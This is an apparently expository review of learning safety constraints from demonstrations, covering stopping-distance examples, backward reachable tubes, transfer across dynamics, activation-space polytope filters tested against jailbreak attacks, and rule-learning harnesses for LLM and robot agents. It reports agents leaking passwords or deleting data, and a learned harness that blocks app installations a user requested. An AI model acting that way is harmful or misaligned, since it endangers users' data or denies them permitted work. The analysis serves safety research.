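A car travelling at speed v and braking with deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 20 m/s, it needs 25 metres on a dry road, where it might brake at 8 m/s², but 50 metres on a wet road, where it might brake at only 4 m/s².

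Suppose a learner watches careful drivers approach stationary lorries on dry roads. At 20 m/s, they never get closer than 25 metres. With enough recordings at different speeds, the learner can work out that a distance d is forbidden when d < v²/16, which is exactly right for a dry road.

On a wet road, the rule would classify a car as safe when it is 30 metres from a lorry and travelling at 20 m/s, although it can no longer stop in time. If a safety filter lets the car continue until it is 25 metres away and then brakes as hard as possible, the car hits the lorry at √(400 − 2 × 4 × 25), or about 14 m/s (roughly 50 km/h).

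A learner trained on recordings from wet roads would make the opposite error. It would infer a minimum distance of v²/8 and, on a dry road, keep cars twice as far from lorries as necessary.

### Why the expert's behaviour reveals the tube

The learner in this example has not found the lorry, which is the failure set. It has found the backward reachable tube, which also contains every state from which the car can no longer avoid the lorry. Qadri and colleagues prove that no safe demonstration can distinguish the two. Their proof has two steps:

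1. An expert who avoids only the failure set also stays out of the tube, because entering the tube would make failure unavoidable.
2. An expert who avoids the tube also stays out of the failure set, because the tube contains it.

The two experts therefore have the same policies to choose from, and if they have the same goal, they choose the same ones. For example, a driver who thinks only about avoiding the lorry will brake at the same point as one who has memorised the stopping distances.

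This shows that the demonstrations fit both sets, but not which one a learner will find. Qadri and colleagues answer that with a theorem about a single round of constraint learning. The learner begins without any constraint and trains a policy that maximises reward but also acts somewhat randomly. Because of the randomness, this policy sometimes visits every state, including those in the tube. A classifier then compares the learner's states with the expert's. The best possible classifier gives each state s the score

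log( ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) )

where ρ measures how often each of them visits the state. The expert never enters the tube, so the score is infinite there. The expert visits every other state at least occasionally, so the score is finite everywhere else. The states with an infinite score are exactly the tube.

The theorem assumes perfect training, a classifier that can represent any function of the state, and an expert who acts with some randomness and so covers every safe state. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Qadri and colleagues note that demonstrations of several tasks can help, because the experts then only have to cover the safe states together. If they miss some safe states, the formula gives those an infinite score too, and the learner forbids them along with the tube.

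This assumption also explains why the theorem is consistent with Chou and colleagues' proof that demonstrations can identify only a thin outer layer of a forbidden region. If the experts have visited every safe state, a learner can conclude that any unvisited state is dangerous, but Chou and colleagues do not assume that they have.

### Two cars and one obstacle

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car moved forward at 0.6 by default, and a disturbance could push it by up to 0.6 along each axis. An agile version of the car could change its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 in either direction, and a less agile version could change them by up to 0.7. When facing the obstacle, the agile car could back away at 0.9, faster than the disturbance could push it forward, while the less agile one could back away at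 only 0.1.

For each car, they collected about 200 demonstrations, with different starts and goals, from software experts that had access to the obstacle's location. They then ran five rounds of Kim and colleagues' algorithm. For comparison, they computed the true tubes on a grid of eight million points, using a standard method from control theory.

Both the true tube and the learned forbidden set were larger for the less agile car. Over three training runs per car, the learned sets approximated the tubes. The researchers attribute the errors to gaps in the demonstrations. They could not easily add more tasks, because the algorithm has to train a new policy for each one.

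The experiment is small, with one obstacle and three state variables, but it helps explain earlier results. Many tests of constraint learning use agile robots, which can turn away from an obstacle almost at the last moment. For these robots, the tube is nearly the same as the obstacle, so the learner appears to have found the obstacle itself.

### Taking the tube to another vehicle

Whether the dry-road rule is dangerous on a wet road depends on how the car uses it. A filter that checks only the current state will brake too late. A planner with a model of wet-road braking can search for a trajectory that obeys the rule all the way to the lorry. From 20 m/s, it has to start braking 50 metres from the lorry. If it starts at 49, it breaks the rule just before it reaches the lorry. The planner therefore recovers the correct wet-road distance from the dry-road rule.

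| Rule learned on | Used on | Distance needed | Braking starts if the car checks only its current state | Braking starts if the car plans with the right brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | Wet road | 50 m | 25 m | 50 m |
| Wet road | Dry road | 25 m | 50 m | 50 m |

Qadri and colleagues analyse only the planning case. They conclude that a tube from a less agile system makes a more agile one too cautious, as in the bottom row. They also say that a tube from a moderately agile system makes a less agile one too cautious, but the top row is a counterexample. From any state outside the new, larger tube, the vehicle can stay outside that tube indefinitely, and therefore outside the old tube, which lies inside it. The old tube therefore doesn't rule out anything safe for the new vehicle.

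The planner still has to know that the road is wet. If it assumes dry brakes, it makes the same mistake as the filter.

If the learner could recover the failure set, it could compute each vehicle's tube from it, and both kinds of error would disappear. Qadri and colleagues suggest, as future work, learning a separate constraint from each of several systems and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. This would not help with the two roads, because the dry tube lies inside the wet one, so the overlap is just the dry tube. It would work better with vehicles that have different strengths, such as one that brakes well and another that steers well.

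Another option is to give the learner better features. If the recordings include the braking deceleration a, the learner can infer the rule d ≥ v²/(2a) from demonstrations on both roads, and that rule also applies on gravel or snow. Qadri and colleagues point out that claims about transferable rewards often rely on features like this, which do not depend on the dynamics. But someone has to realise that braking deceleration matters and find a way to measure it.

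### What the tube is good for

For the original vehicle, the tube is more useful than the failure set. Suppose a car is learning to drive in a simulator and gets a warning only when it hits a lorry. At 20 m/s, it can no longer stop in time once it is within 25 metres of the lorry, and it covers that distance in 1.25 seconds. If it makes ten decisions a second, it makes about twelve after its last chance to brake. The learner may spend many trials adjusting these decisions, although none of them could have prevented the crash. With the tube as its constraint, it gets the warning as soon as it passes the last safe braking point.

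Qadri and colleagues expect a learner given the tube to need fewer trials to find a good safe policy, but they do not measure the reduction. They compare the tube to a value function and the failure set to a reward. A value function already takes later consequences into account and is easier to act on than a reward, but it is harder to transfer.

The result also lets engineers use constraint learning to estimate tubes from only safe demonstrations and the expert's reward. The usual methods start from a known failure set.

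### Choosing which conditions to learn from

If demonstrations under one set of dynamics leave a constraint ambiguous, the learner could ask for demonstrations under others. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose those dynamics, though for learning rewards rather than constraints. The learner has a fixed set of environments that share a reward but differ in their dynamics, and in each round it picks one for the expert to demonstrate in.

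The method measures how strongly the expert's behaviour in each environment would respond to small changes in the reward. An environment is worth choosing if the expert's behaviour there would respond to changes that would not have affected the earlier demonstrations. The learner first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the most informative one.

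Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in the worst of the available environments then falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds. The number of environments affects only the length of the first phase. An environment outside the set has a second source of error. If its best policy depends on a part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, more demonstrations in those environments cannot reduce that error.

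In a test with 100 random mazes, active selection without the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. Another test measured how well the learned rewards worked in 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. The table shows the loss in the worst of these environments, multiplied by 100, for two training sets. The environments in one set all differed from each other to a similar degree, while the other set included some that were much more unusual than the rest.

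| Method | Similar differences | Mixed differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection, both phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through the environments | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert's actions from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Most of the benefit in the first column comes from using several environments at all. Careful selection matters more when some environments are unusual.

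The available environments also restrict what a learner can find out about constraints. If every demonstration takes place on level ground, the learner cannot find out how a slope changes the safe distance. The 1/n guarantee does not carry over directly, because it depends on the expert's behaviour changing smoothly with the reward, and moving a hard limit that the expert never approaches does not affect that behaviour. To learn a constraint, it would make more sense to choose conditions in which the limit affects what the expert does, much as Qiu and colleagues choose starts and goals.

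The active learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. With no goal to aim for, the simulated expert wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were worth the same. This result could be especially useful for learning constraints, because an expert who wandered this way while avoiding hazards would also provide the coverage that Qadri and colleagues' theorem needs. Human experts rarely wander at random, though, and a demonstrator on a real icy road would be taking a risk to collect data. A simulator avoids that risk if it models the ice correctly.

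### Known hazards in new places

A rule can still apply in a new place if it describes the hazard rather than its location, as Chou and colleagues' rule about slope does. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns rules about the order of events, such as waiting until a traffic light turns green. It builds formulas from comparisons like "this measurement is below θ" and words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A genetic algorithm combines and alters the formulas, favouring short ones that every demonstration satisfies and many of the learner's own trajectories break. The method then trains a new policy under the best formula and repeats the process.

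In one experiment, a robot had to push a peg into a shallow hole while keeping the two in contact. The learned rule also worked on a real robot with the hole tilted in a new way. In four simulated tasks, Cho and colleagues' method had the lowest violation scores of the methods they compared.

A rule tied to fixed positions is much less useful when a hazard moves. Yue and colleagues' guarantee for hard constraints covers only what is forbidden in both the original and the new environment. If a ditch three squares wide shifts by one square, the old rule still forbids two of its squares, but it allows the third and forbids a square that is now safe. If the ditch shifts by three squares or more, the guarantee covers none of it.

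Some researchers try to learn what related constraints have in common, so that a few demonstrations are enough for each new task. Liu and Zhu (2024), in *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, learn a starting point for the reward and another for the cost from a group of earlier tasks. On a new task, the learner adjusts the reward with one training step and chooses cost parameters η that minimise

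G(η) + (λ/2) ‖η − ω‖²

Here G is the usual objective for fitting a cost to the new demonstrations, ω is the starting point, and λ controls how close the learner stays to ω. As a simplified example, suppose earlier streets all had a speed limit of 50 km/h and the demonstrations on a new street suggest 30. If the earlier limit and the new demonstrations have equal weight, the learner settles on 40.

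This shortcut reduces the number of demonstrations needed when the new task resembles the earlier ones, but it can be unsafe when the new task is stricter. Liu and Zhu prove that the error is small if the new task is close enough to the training tasks. Their proof allows the rewards, costs and limits to differ between tasks but requires the same dynamics. It therefore does not cover a change from a dry road to a wet one.

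*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) allows goals, obstacles, and dynamics (such as friction or joint damping) to vary, but it does not infer constraints from demonstrations. The agent trains in simulators where it may break the constraints, and the safety guarantee requires the real environment to come from the same distribution as the simulated ones.

### A kind of hazard nobody demonstrated

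None of these experiments tests a learned constraint on a kind of hazard that was absent from all the training data. Yue and colleagues kept the same forbidden squares, Qadri and colleagues used the same obstacle throughout, and Cho and colleagues' robot encountered a familiar hole at a new angle. The closest test is Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiment, in which lava appeared only on the test maps. Their robot started from a written reward instead of demonstrations, and it avoided the lava only when its measurements distinguished lava from familiar terrain.

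A proper test could use a simulated delivery robot and ten kinds of hazard, such as deep water, ice, trams and loose dogs. The researchers would train the learner on demonstrations that contain nine of them, test it in places that contain the tenth, and repeat this, holding out each hazard in turn. They would also have to keep the held-out hazard out of the data used to set thresholds and out of any simulator the robot practises in.

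The test places should also contain harmless unfamiliar things. Otherwise a robot that avoids everything new would get a perfect score. For the same reason, the researchers should count completed deliveries and requests for help as well as accidents. They could then compare the learner with one that had seen all ten hazards and one that only repeats demonstrated routes.

Each hazard should appear in two versions, one that the robot's sensors can detect and one that they cannot. A method may recognise the detectable version as unusual. If it also avoids the undetectable version while taking new routes, researchers should check whether information about the hazard has leaked into the training data.

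Running the test thousands of times with the same ten kinds of hazard would not make up for having so few kinds. If a method copes with all ten, the 95% upper bound on the share of kinds that would defeat it is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. Reducing the bound to 5% would take 59 kinds without a failure. This calculation assumes the chosen hazards are a random sample of those the robot will meet, but researchers can include only hazards they have thought of. A separate team could choose the hazards in secret so that the method's designers could not prepare for them.

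## AI agents whose dangerous states nobody listed

Researchers could test a delivery robot on fifty kinds of hazard, but an agent that works through language, code and tools can run into far more. Such an agent consists of a large language model and a *harness*, the software and text that give the model its instructions, memory, tools and permissions. The agent can write and run programs, send messages, change files or control a robot.

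*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of how an AI agent can cause harm. An agent told to clean up temporary files may run a command that deletes everything on the computer. An agent may also read a file of passwords and then contact an outside server. Each step is routine, but together they may leak the passwords. A list of forbidden actions would miss such combinations, and nobody could list them all, since even 100 kinds of action can form a million sequences of three.

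### Four assumptions and a full disk

Suppose an agent learns from recordings of a careful administrator how to free up disk space on a company's servers. Most methods developed for robots assume a known reward, a fixed set of features, stable dynamics, and a competent expert with the same options as the learner.

A learner has to know the reward to recognise what the administrator passed up. Suppose the administrator had to free 50 GB, deleted 60 GB of temporary files and kept 200 GB of old backups. If the reward is the amount of space freed, the administrator passed up a lot of reward by keeping the backups, so they must be off limits. If the reward is for reaching 50 GB, deleting the backups would have gained nothing, so the recording gives no evidence about whether they are off limits. An instruction such as "free up some space" is consistent with either reward.

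Lindner and colleagues' method works without a known reward but still needs a fixed list of features. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) describe writing as a decision process. The state is all the text so far, and the action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so a rule against every state missing from the recordings would forbid almost everything. The learner has to reduce the text to a manageable set of features, and any danger that depends on something else becomes a hazard of unknown kind. For example, if the features include a file's size, age and type but not whether another copy exists, the learner cannot tell a spare backup from the only remaining copy.

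The dynamics change too. Ma and colleagues point out that developers keep updating models, adding tools and revising instructions, so rules that worked at first begin to block harmless actions or miss new dangers. Suppose deleted files used to stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, and a new tool erases them at once. The failure set is still the permanent loss of data, but an agent that deletes the wrong file can no longer recover it.

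### No demonstrations of restraint

The administrator works on one server at a time, while the agent can log in to 10,000 and finish its work before anybody notices. The administrator could not have carried out a mass deletion, so the lack of one in the recordings is not evidence that they chose to avoid it.

Chou and colleagues' method compares the expert only with trajectories the expert could have taken, so it would correctly infer nothing about mass deletion. A learner that compares the agent's behaviour with the administrator's could forbid mass deletion for the wrong reason, by mistaking the administrator's limited speed and attention for a rule. The same mistake could lead it to forbid the agent from reading 10,000 error logs at once, which is harmless and may be why the company wanted an agent. Scobee and Sastry's learner had a similar problem, because it could not tell a speed limit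 from a weak engine.

Copying the administrator step by step would avoid mass deletion, but it would also give up most of the agent's advantages. Other agents could demonstrate how to work on 10,000 servers, but someone would first have to show that those agents were safe. Asking a mentor would help less than usual, because a person who has never acted at that scale may not know what to avoid.

### A polytope inside a language model

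Chen and colleagues adapt Lindner and colleagues' idea to language models. They use the model's *activations*, the numbers that one of its internal layers computes as it processes text, in place of features chosen by a designer. The layer has 4,096 activations in two of the models they tested and 1,536 in the third. They hope that training on huge amounts of text has already produced features for most kinds of harm.

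Computing a convex hull is impossible with so many dimensions. With N points in d dimensions, the running time of Quickhull grows as N to the power of d/2, which is N²⁰⁴⁸ for the larger models. The researchers therefore train a classifier on text labelled safe or unsafe. An additional layer turns the activations into features f, and the text counts as safe if

φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K

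Each of these K inequalities defines one flat side, or facet, of a polytope. Training adjusts the directions φₖ and the limits ξₖ until safe examples fall inside the polytope and unsafe ones fall outside. The method checks the model's activations before each new token. If they are outside the polytope, it looks for the smallest change that would bring them back inside, and the model continues from there.

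Lindner and colleagues' guarantee requires only safe demonstrations and concerns averages over whole policies. It does not carry over to the new method, which uses their geometry but needs examples of harm and evaluates individual pieces of text.

The researchers tested the polytope against nine attacks meant to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. They trained it on examples of the three most effective attacks, leaving out an especially strong one that they used only for testing. The table shows the average success rate across all nine attacks.

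| Model | Without the polytope | With the polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92 | 0.26 |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77 | 3.25 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57 | 11.81 |

The models did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge. However, Chen and colleagues observed that under many attacks the method could make the models, especially Ministral, write incoherent text. Incoherent answers are rarely harmful, so some of the improvement may come from the incoherence, much as the simulated car was safe because it stood still.

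These results show that the polytope can cope with some unfamiliar attacks, but not that it recognises unfamiliar harms. A new attack changes how somebody asks for, say, instructions for making a weapon, but the harm is the same. In a separate analysis with 14 categories of harm, individual facets specialised in subjects such as kidnapping or bullying without category labels, but the training data contained examples from all the categories.

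In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) simplify the method by training a separate classifier for each of the 14 categories. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations so that only a few features are active at once. With these features, two facets were enough for 12 categories on Qwen3.5-9B, and accuracy in those categories was 95% to 99%. On the version without instruction training, accuracy fell to about 81% in one category.

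High accuracy on labelled text does not guarantee a useful filter. On 482 prompts, the smaller Qwen2-1.5B blocked 82.4% of harmful requests without a polytope and 84.1% with one, but the share of helpful requests it allowed fell from 96.5% to 89.3%. Uehara and colleagues leave the detection of new types of harm to future work, and a classifier for each of the fourteen known categories gives no obvious way to recognise a new one.

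### Rules from recorded actions

Agents can also do harm with commands that look ordinary as text, so two studies from 2026 learn from recordings of what agents did. Ma and colleagues' system, AutoSpec, starts from rules written by experts and revises them using recordings that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Each round has three steps:

1. It applies the current rules to the recordings and collects the false alarms and the unsafe runs that the rules missed.
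2. It searches a library of yes-or-no properties, called predicates, for the smallest combination that separates the missed runs from the false alarms.
3. It uses these predicates to add conditions, exceptions or new rules, and keeps the best-scoring version.

In one example, a rule flagged every network call, including those of nine harmless scripts installing software. AutoSpec added an exception for software installers. It then found that the rule had missed a script stealing passwords, and added a second rule against reading credentials and contacting an outside server.

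The researchers used 191 recordings of agents running code and 100 of simulated household robots. On the 30% of recordings held out for testing, the learned rules had an F1 score of 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots. For robots, the rules missed 11% of the unsafe runs, and a fifth of their alarms were false. The split was random, and the unsafe code came from 25 categories with up to four recordings each, so most of the unsafe code recordings in the test set probably belonged to categories that also appeared in training.

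AutoSpec can use only the 16 to 24 predicates in its library for each domain. If none of them describes the hazard, no rule can separate the safe runs from the unsafe ones. Ma and colleagues suggest treating the errors that remain as a sign that the library needs a new predicate. A learner that discards contradictory trajectories loses this sign, but the errors appear only after somebody has labelled a run as unsafe.

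*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write rules for an agent based on its failures. The model identifies which part of the harness should have prevented each failure, then edits the agent's instructions, safety rules, stored lessons or tool permissions. The system keeps an edit only if the agent becomes safer and no less useful. The agent used DeepSeek-V3.2, and GPT-5.5 wrote the edits over 20 rounds, using 15 tasks that the agent performed both normally and under five kinds of attack.

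The table gives results in per cent. The first two columns come from 185 other tasks in the same benchmark. The last comes from AgentHarm, a separate benchmark in which users ask agents to do harmful things.

| Protection | Unsafe behaviour without an attack | Successful attacks | Harm score on AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9 | 34.6 | 51.9 |
| General safety instructions | 37.8 | 28.5 | 39.2 |
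| SHE, starting harness | 25.7 | 8.6 | 19.8 |
| SHE, after learning | 19.8 | 5.5 | 9.8 |

Qu and colleagues present the AgentHarm result as evidence that the rules work on unseen risks. The harm score fell by 42.1 points, but 32.1 of those came from the starting harness, which contained only a few general rules and permissions. The other 10 came from learning. The overall score also does not show how much of the gain came from kinds of harm that were absent from the first benchmark.

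The learned rules depend heavily on who labels the failures. In one case, a user asked the agent to download the best note-taking app to a phone. The agent tried to install one, and the benchmark classed this as unsafe on the grounds that an agent should only recommend apps. The system then learned to block installations. Many users would consider that a false prohibition, since the user had asked for the installation.

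### Robots that turned their mistakes into rules

Robot agents can learn such rules without labelled recordings, because some of their mistakes are obvious. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent access to real robots' cameras and controls but no demonstrations of the tasks. The agent tried each task, wrote programs to automate what worked, and kept notes for later attempts, while the underlying language model stayed the same.

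Three of its mistakes led to new rules:

- A mobile robot turned on the spot and swung the rear of its base into a cabinet. From then on, the agent checked every movement of the base against the area it would sweep.
- The same robot overloaded its wrist while lifting a bucket from a squat. The operator had it stand up first, and the agent stored this as a rule.
- A robot arm hit a camera with its elbow while using an air fryer. The agent then restricted the arm to natural postures that kept it clear of the cameras.

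The agent later applied the camera rule in a new situation, refusing to pick up a banana because its forearm would have passed within about a centimetre of the camera. It asked the operator to move the banana. The rule about the swept area should transfer even better, since it applies to any obstacle the robot can detect.

These are individual incidents, and the study does not compare accident rates with and without the rules. The agent also learned each rule only after something had gone wrong. That was acceptable because the robot could continue after hitting a cabinet, but an agent that has erased the last backup cannot use the lesson to recover it. In the bucket incident, a person also had to supply the solution.

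### Twelve millimetres that no tool reported

A robot may not be able to work out a rule even after an accident. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a language-model agent that controlled a simulated arm through nine tools. A second model analyzed the agent's failed attempts and rewrote the rules and facts in the agent's instructions. Every number in a fact had to come from a measurement by one of the tools, which prevented the second model from making numbers up.

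The revised instructions helped the agent finish more tasks within a fixed number of calls to the language model. On tasks whose sequences of skills were absent from training, it originally succeeded in 42 of 99 episodes. Across five separate improvement runs, the improved agent succeeded in 60 to 84.

The researchers counted an episode as unsafe if the arm or gripper touched the table. Across all their tests on held-out tasks, this happened seven times, always with revised instructions. Simulator replays showed that the same part of the right finger touched the table first each time. The tools reported the position of the gripper's tip, but this part was 12 mm below the tip when the gripper pointed straight down. In six of the episodes, the agent had lowered the tip to 12 mm above the table, which left almost no gap under the finger, and closing the gripper was enough to cause contact. In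 the seventh, the gripper was tilted by 8.5 degrees, and the finger hit the table while the tip was 20 mm above it.

This is a hazard of unknown kind. The agent could represent the height of the tip, but the danger depended on the height of the finger. None of the four approaches would have dealt with it reliably:

- Suppose an expert who knew about the finger never lowered the tip below 15 mm, although going lower would have saved time. A learner could infer that tip heights below 15 mm are forbidden. This would have prevented the six contacts at 12 mm but not the one at 20 mm.
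- Repeating the expert's movements exactly would be safe. A new movement could match the expert's tip heights and still tilt the finger into the table.
- After a contact, the model that rewrote the instructions could see that the episode had been unsafe. It could have asked for more clearance, but nothing in the recordings showed how much the robot needed.
- An agent asks a mentor for help when a situation looks unfamiliar or risky. A tip 12 mm above a table looks like neither, and an alarm based on tip positions would have the same blind spot.

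Checking the new instructions before adopting them was also not enough. The system rejected any revision that led to more unsafe episodes than before in 72 practice episodes, but instructions that cause a contact in 1% of episodes will cause none in 72 episodes almost half the time. The original agent had no unsafe episodes in 198 held-out episodes, but it often ran out of calls before finishing, so it grasped fewer objects. As it became more capable, it spent more time close to the table, and its old record did not show that it would be safe there.

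Yang and Xu conclude that the software controlling the arm should enforce a minimum clearance for the whole gripper, and that the agent should not be able to change this limit. They have not yet tested this remedy. It would probably prevent these contacts, but setting the limit requires knowing the gripper's shape. The researchers could identify the responsible part because the simulator tracked every part. The agent did not know about the hazard, but an engineer could have found the part in a drawing.

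The learned instructions also depended on the model that used them. When the researchers gave one successful set to a different language model, that model's successes fell from 21 to 13 of 99. It miscalculated the height when applying a rule about lowering the gripper in one movement, and the robot rejected 108 moves, compared with 14 under the original instructions. By contrast, Qu and colleagues found that their learned harness also made agents based on three other models safer than they were without protection. Replacing the model is therefore a change of dynamics, and only some learned rules still work after it.

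### What models know and what they do

Large language models are trained on text that earlier robots lacked, including accident reports, safety manuals and arguments about what went wrong. The lawn robot had no category for lava, but a current language model can explain what lava would do to the robot. An agent could use such knowledge to add a feature for a hazard that no demonstration contains and to make a reasonable estimate of how dangerous it is. If this knowledge were complete and agents always applied it, they would not need to infer most common hazards from demonstrations.

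In Ma and colleagues' household recordings, an agent based on GPT-5.1-Codex controlled the robot, and 52 of the 100 recordings were unsafe, for example because the robot carried liquids near electronics. The tasks came from a safety benchmark, so this is not a failure rate for ordinary housework. A language model given five safe and five unsafe examples later classified the recordings. It identified 48 of the 52 unsafe ones and raised nine false alarms, while the experts' written rules detected only 17. Language models can detect many household hazards that rule-writers miss, but a language-model agent still created such hazards when it controlled the robot.

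The judge had the advantages of hindsight and labelled examples. It did less well on code, where it missed 12 of 38 unsafe runs. The experts' rules missed only one of these but raised 31 false alarms.

Chen and colleagues' results show a similar gap inside a single model. Their polytope separated safe from unsafe examples with 91% accuracy using Ministral's own activations, yet more than half of the attacks on the unprotected model succeeded. The model often did not act on information it already contained, just as Waymo's taxi in San Antonio kept going after detecting that the water might be too deep.

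Tests by Qu and colleagues suggest that general safety advice is not enough to make an agent apply what it knows. In the tests without attacks, general safety instructions reduced unsafe behaviour from 42.9% to 37.8%, while the starting harness reduced it to 25.7%. The comparison is imperfect because the harness could also block actions outright. The figures also come from one model and depend on the benchmark's definition of safety, which includes the questionable ban on installing apps.

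Another option is to pick out the relevant rules before the agent plans. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes a robot with a collection of written safety rules. A small model selects the rules that apply to the current task and camera image and passes them to the planner. A fixed collection can miss a new hazard, so a separate inspector proposes additional rules. This design makes the system's knowledge easier to check and apply, but the inspector still has to recognise the hazard.

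A language model's general knowledge also leaves out local facts. It may include the fact that a robot's fingers can hit a table or that companies need backups, but not that one part of this gripper is 12 mm below the reported tip or that this file is the last copy. Text written by people mostly describes what people have been able to do, so it probably describes few accidents caused by one agent acting on 10,000 servers at once. General knowledge is therefore likely to be weakest in the situations that human demonstrations also leave out.

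It is difficult to measure how far a model's knowledge of hazards extends, because researchers cannot easily hold out a category of harm that the model has already read about. They could invent a machine with an unusual danger, describe how it works without mentioning the danger, and ask the model what could go wrong. They would then have an agent operate a simulated version without first asking it about hazards. If the model identifies the danger but the agent still triggers it, the agent needs rules that it cannot ignore. If the model does not identify the danger, the agent needs a new sensor, more information or help from someone who knows the machine.
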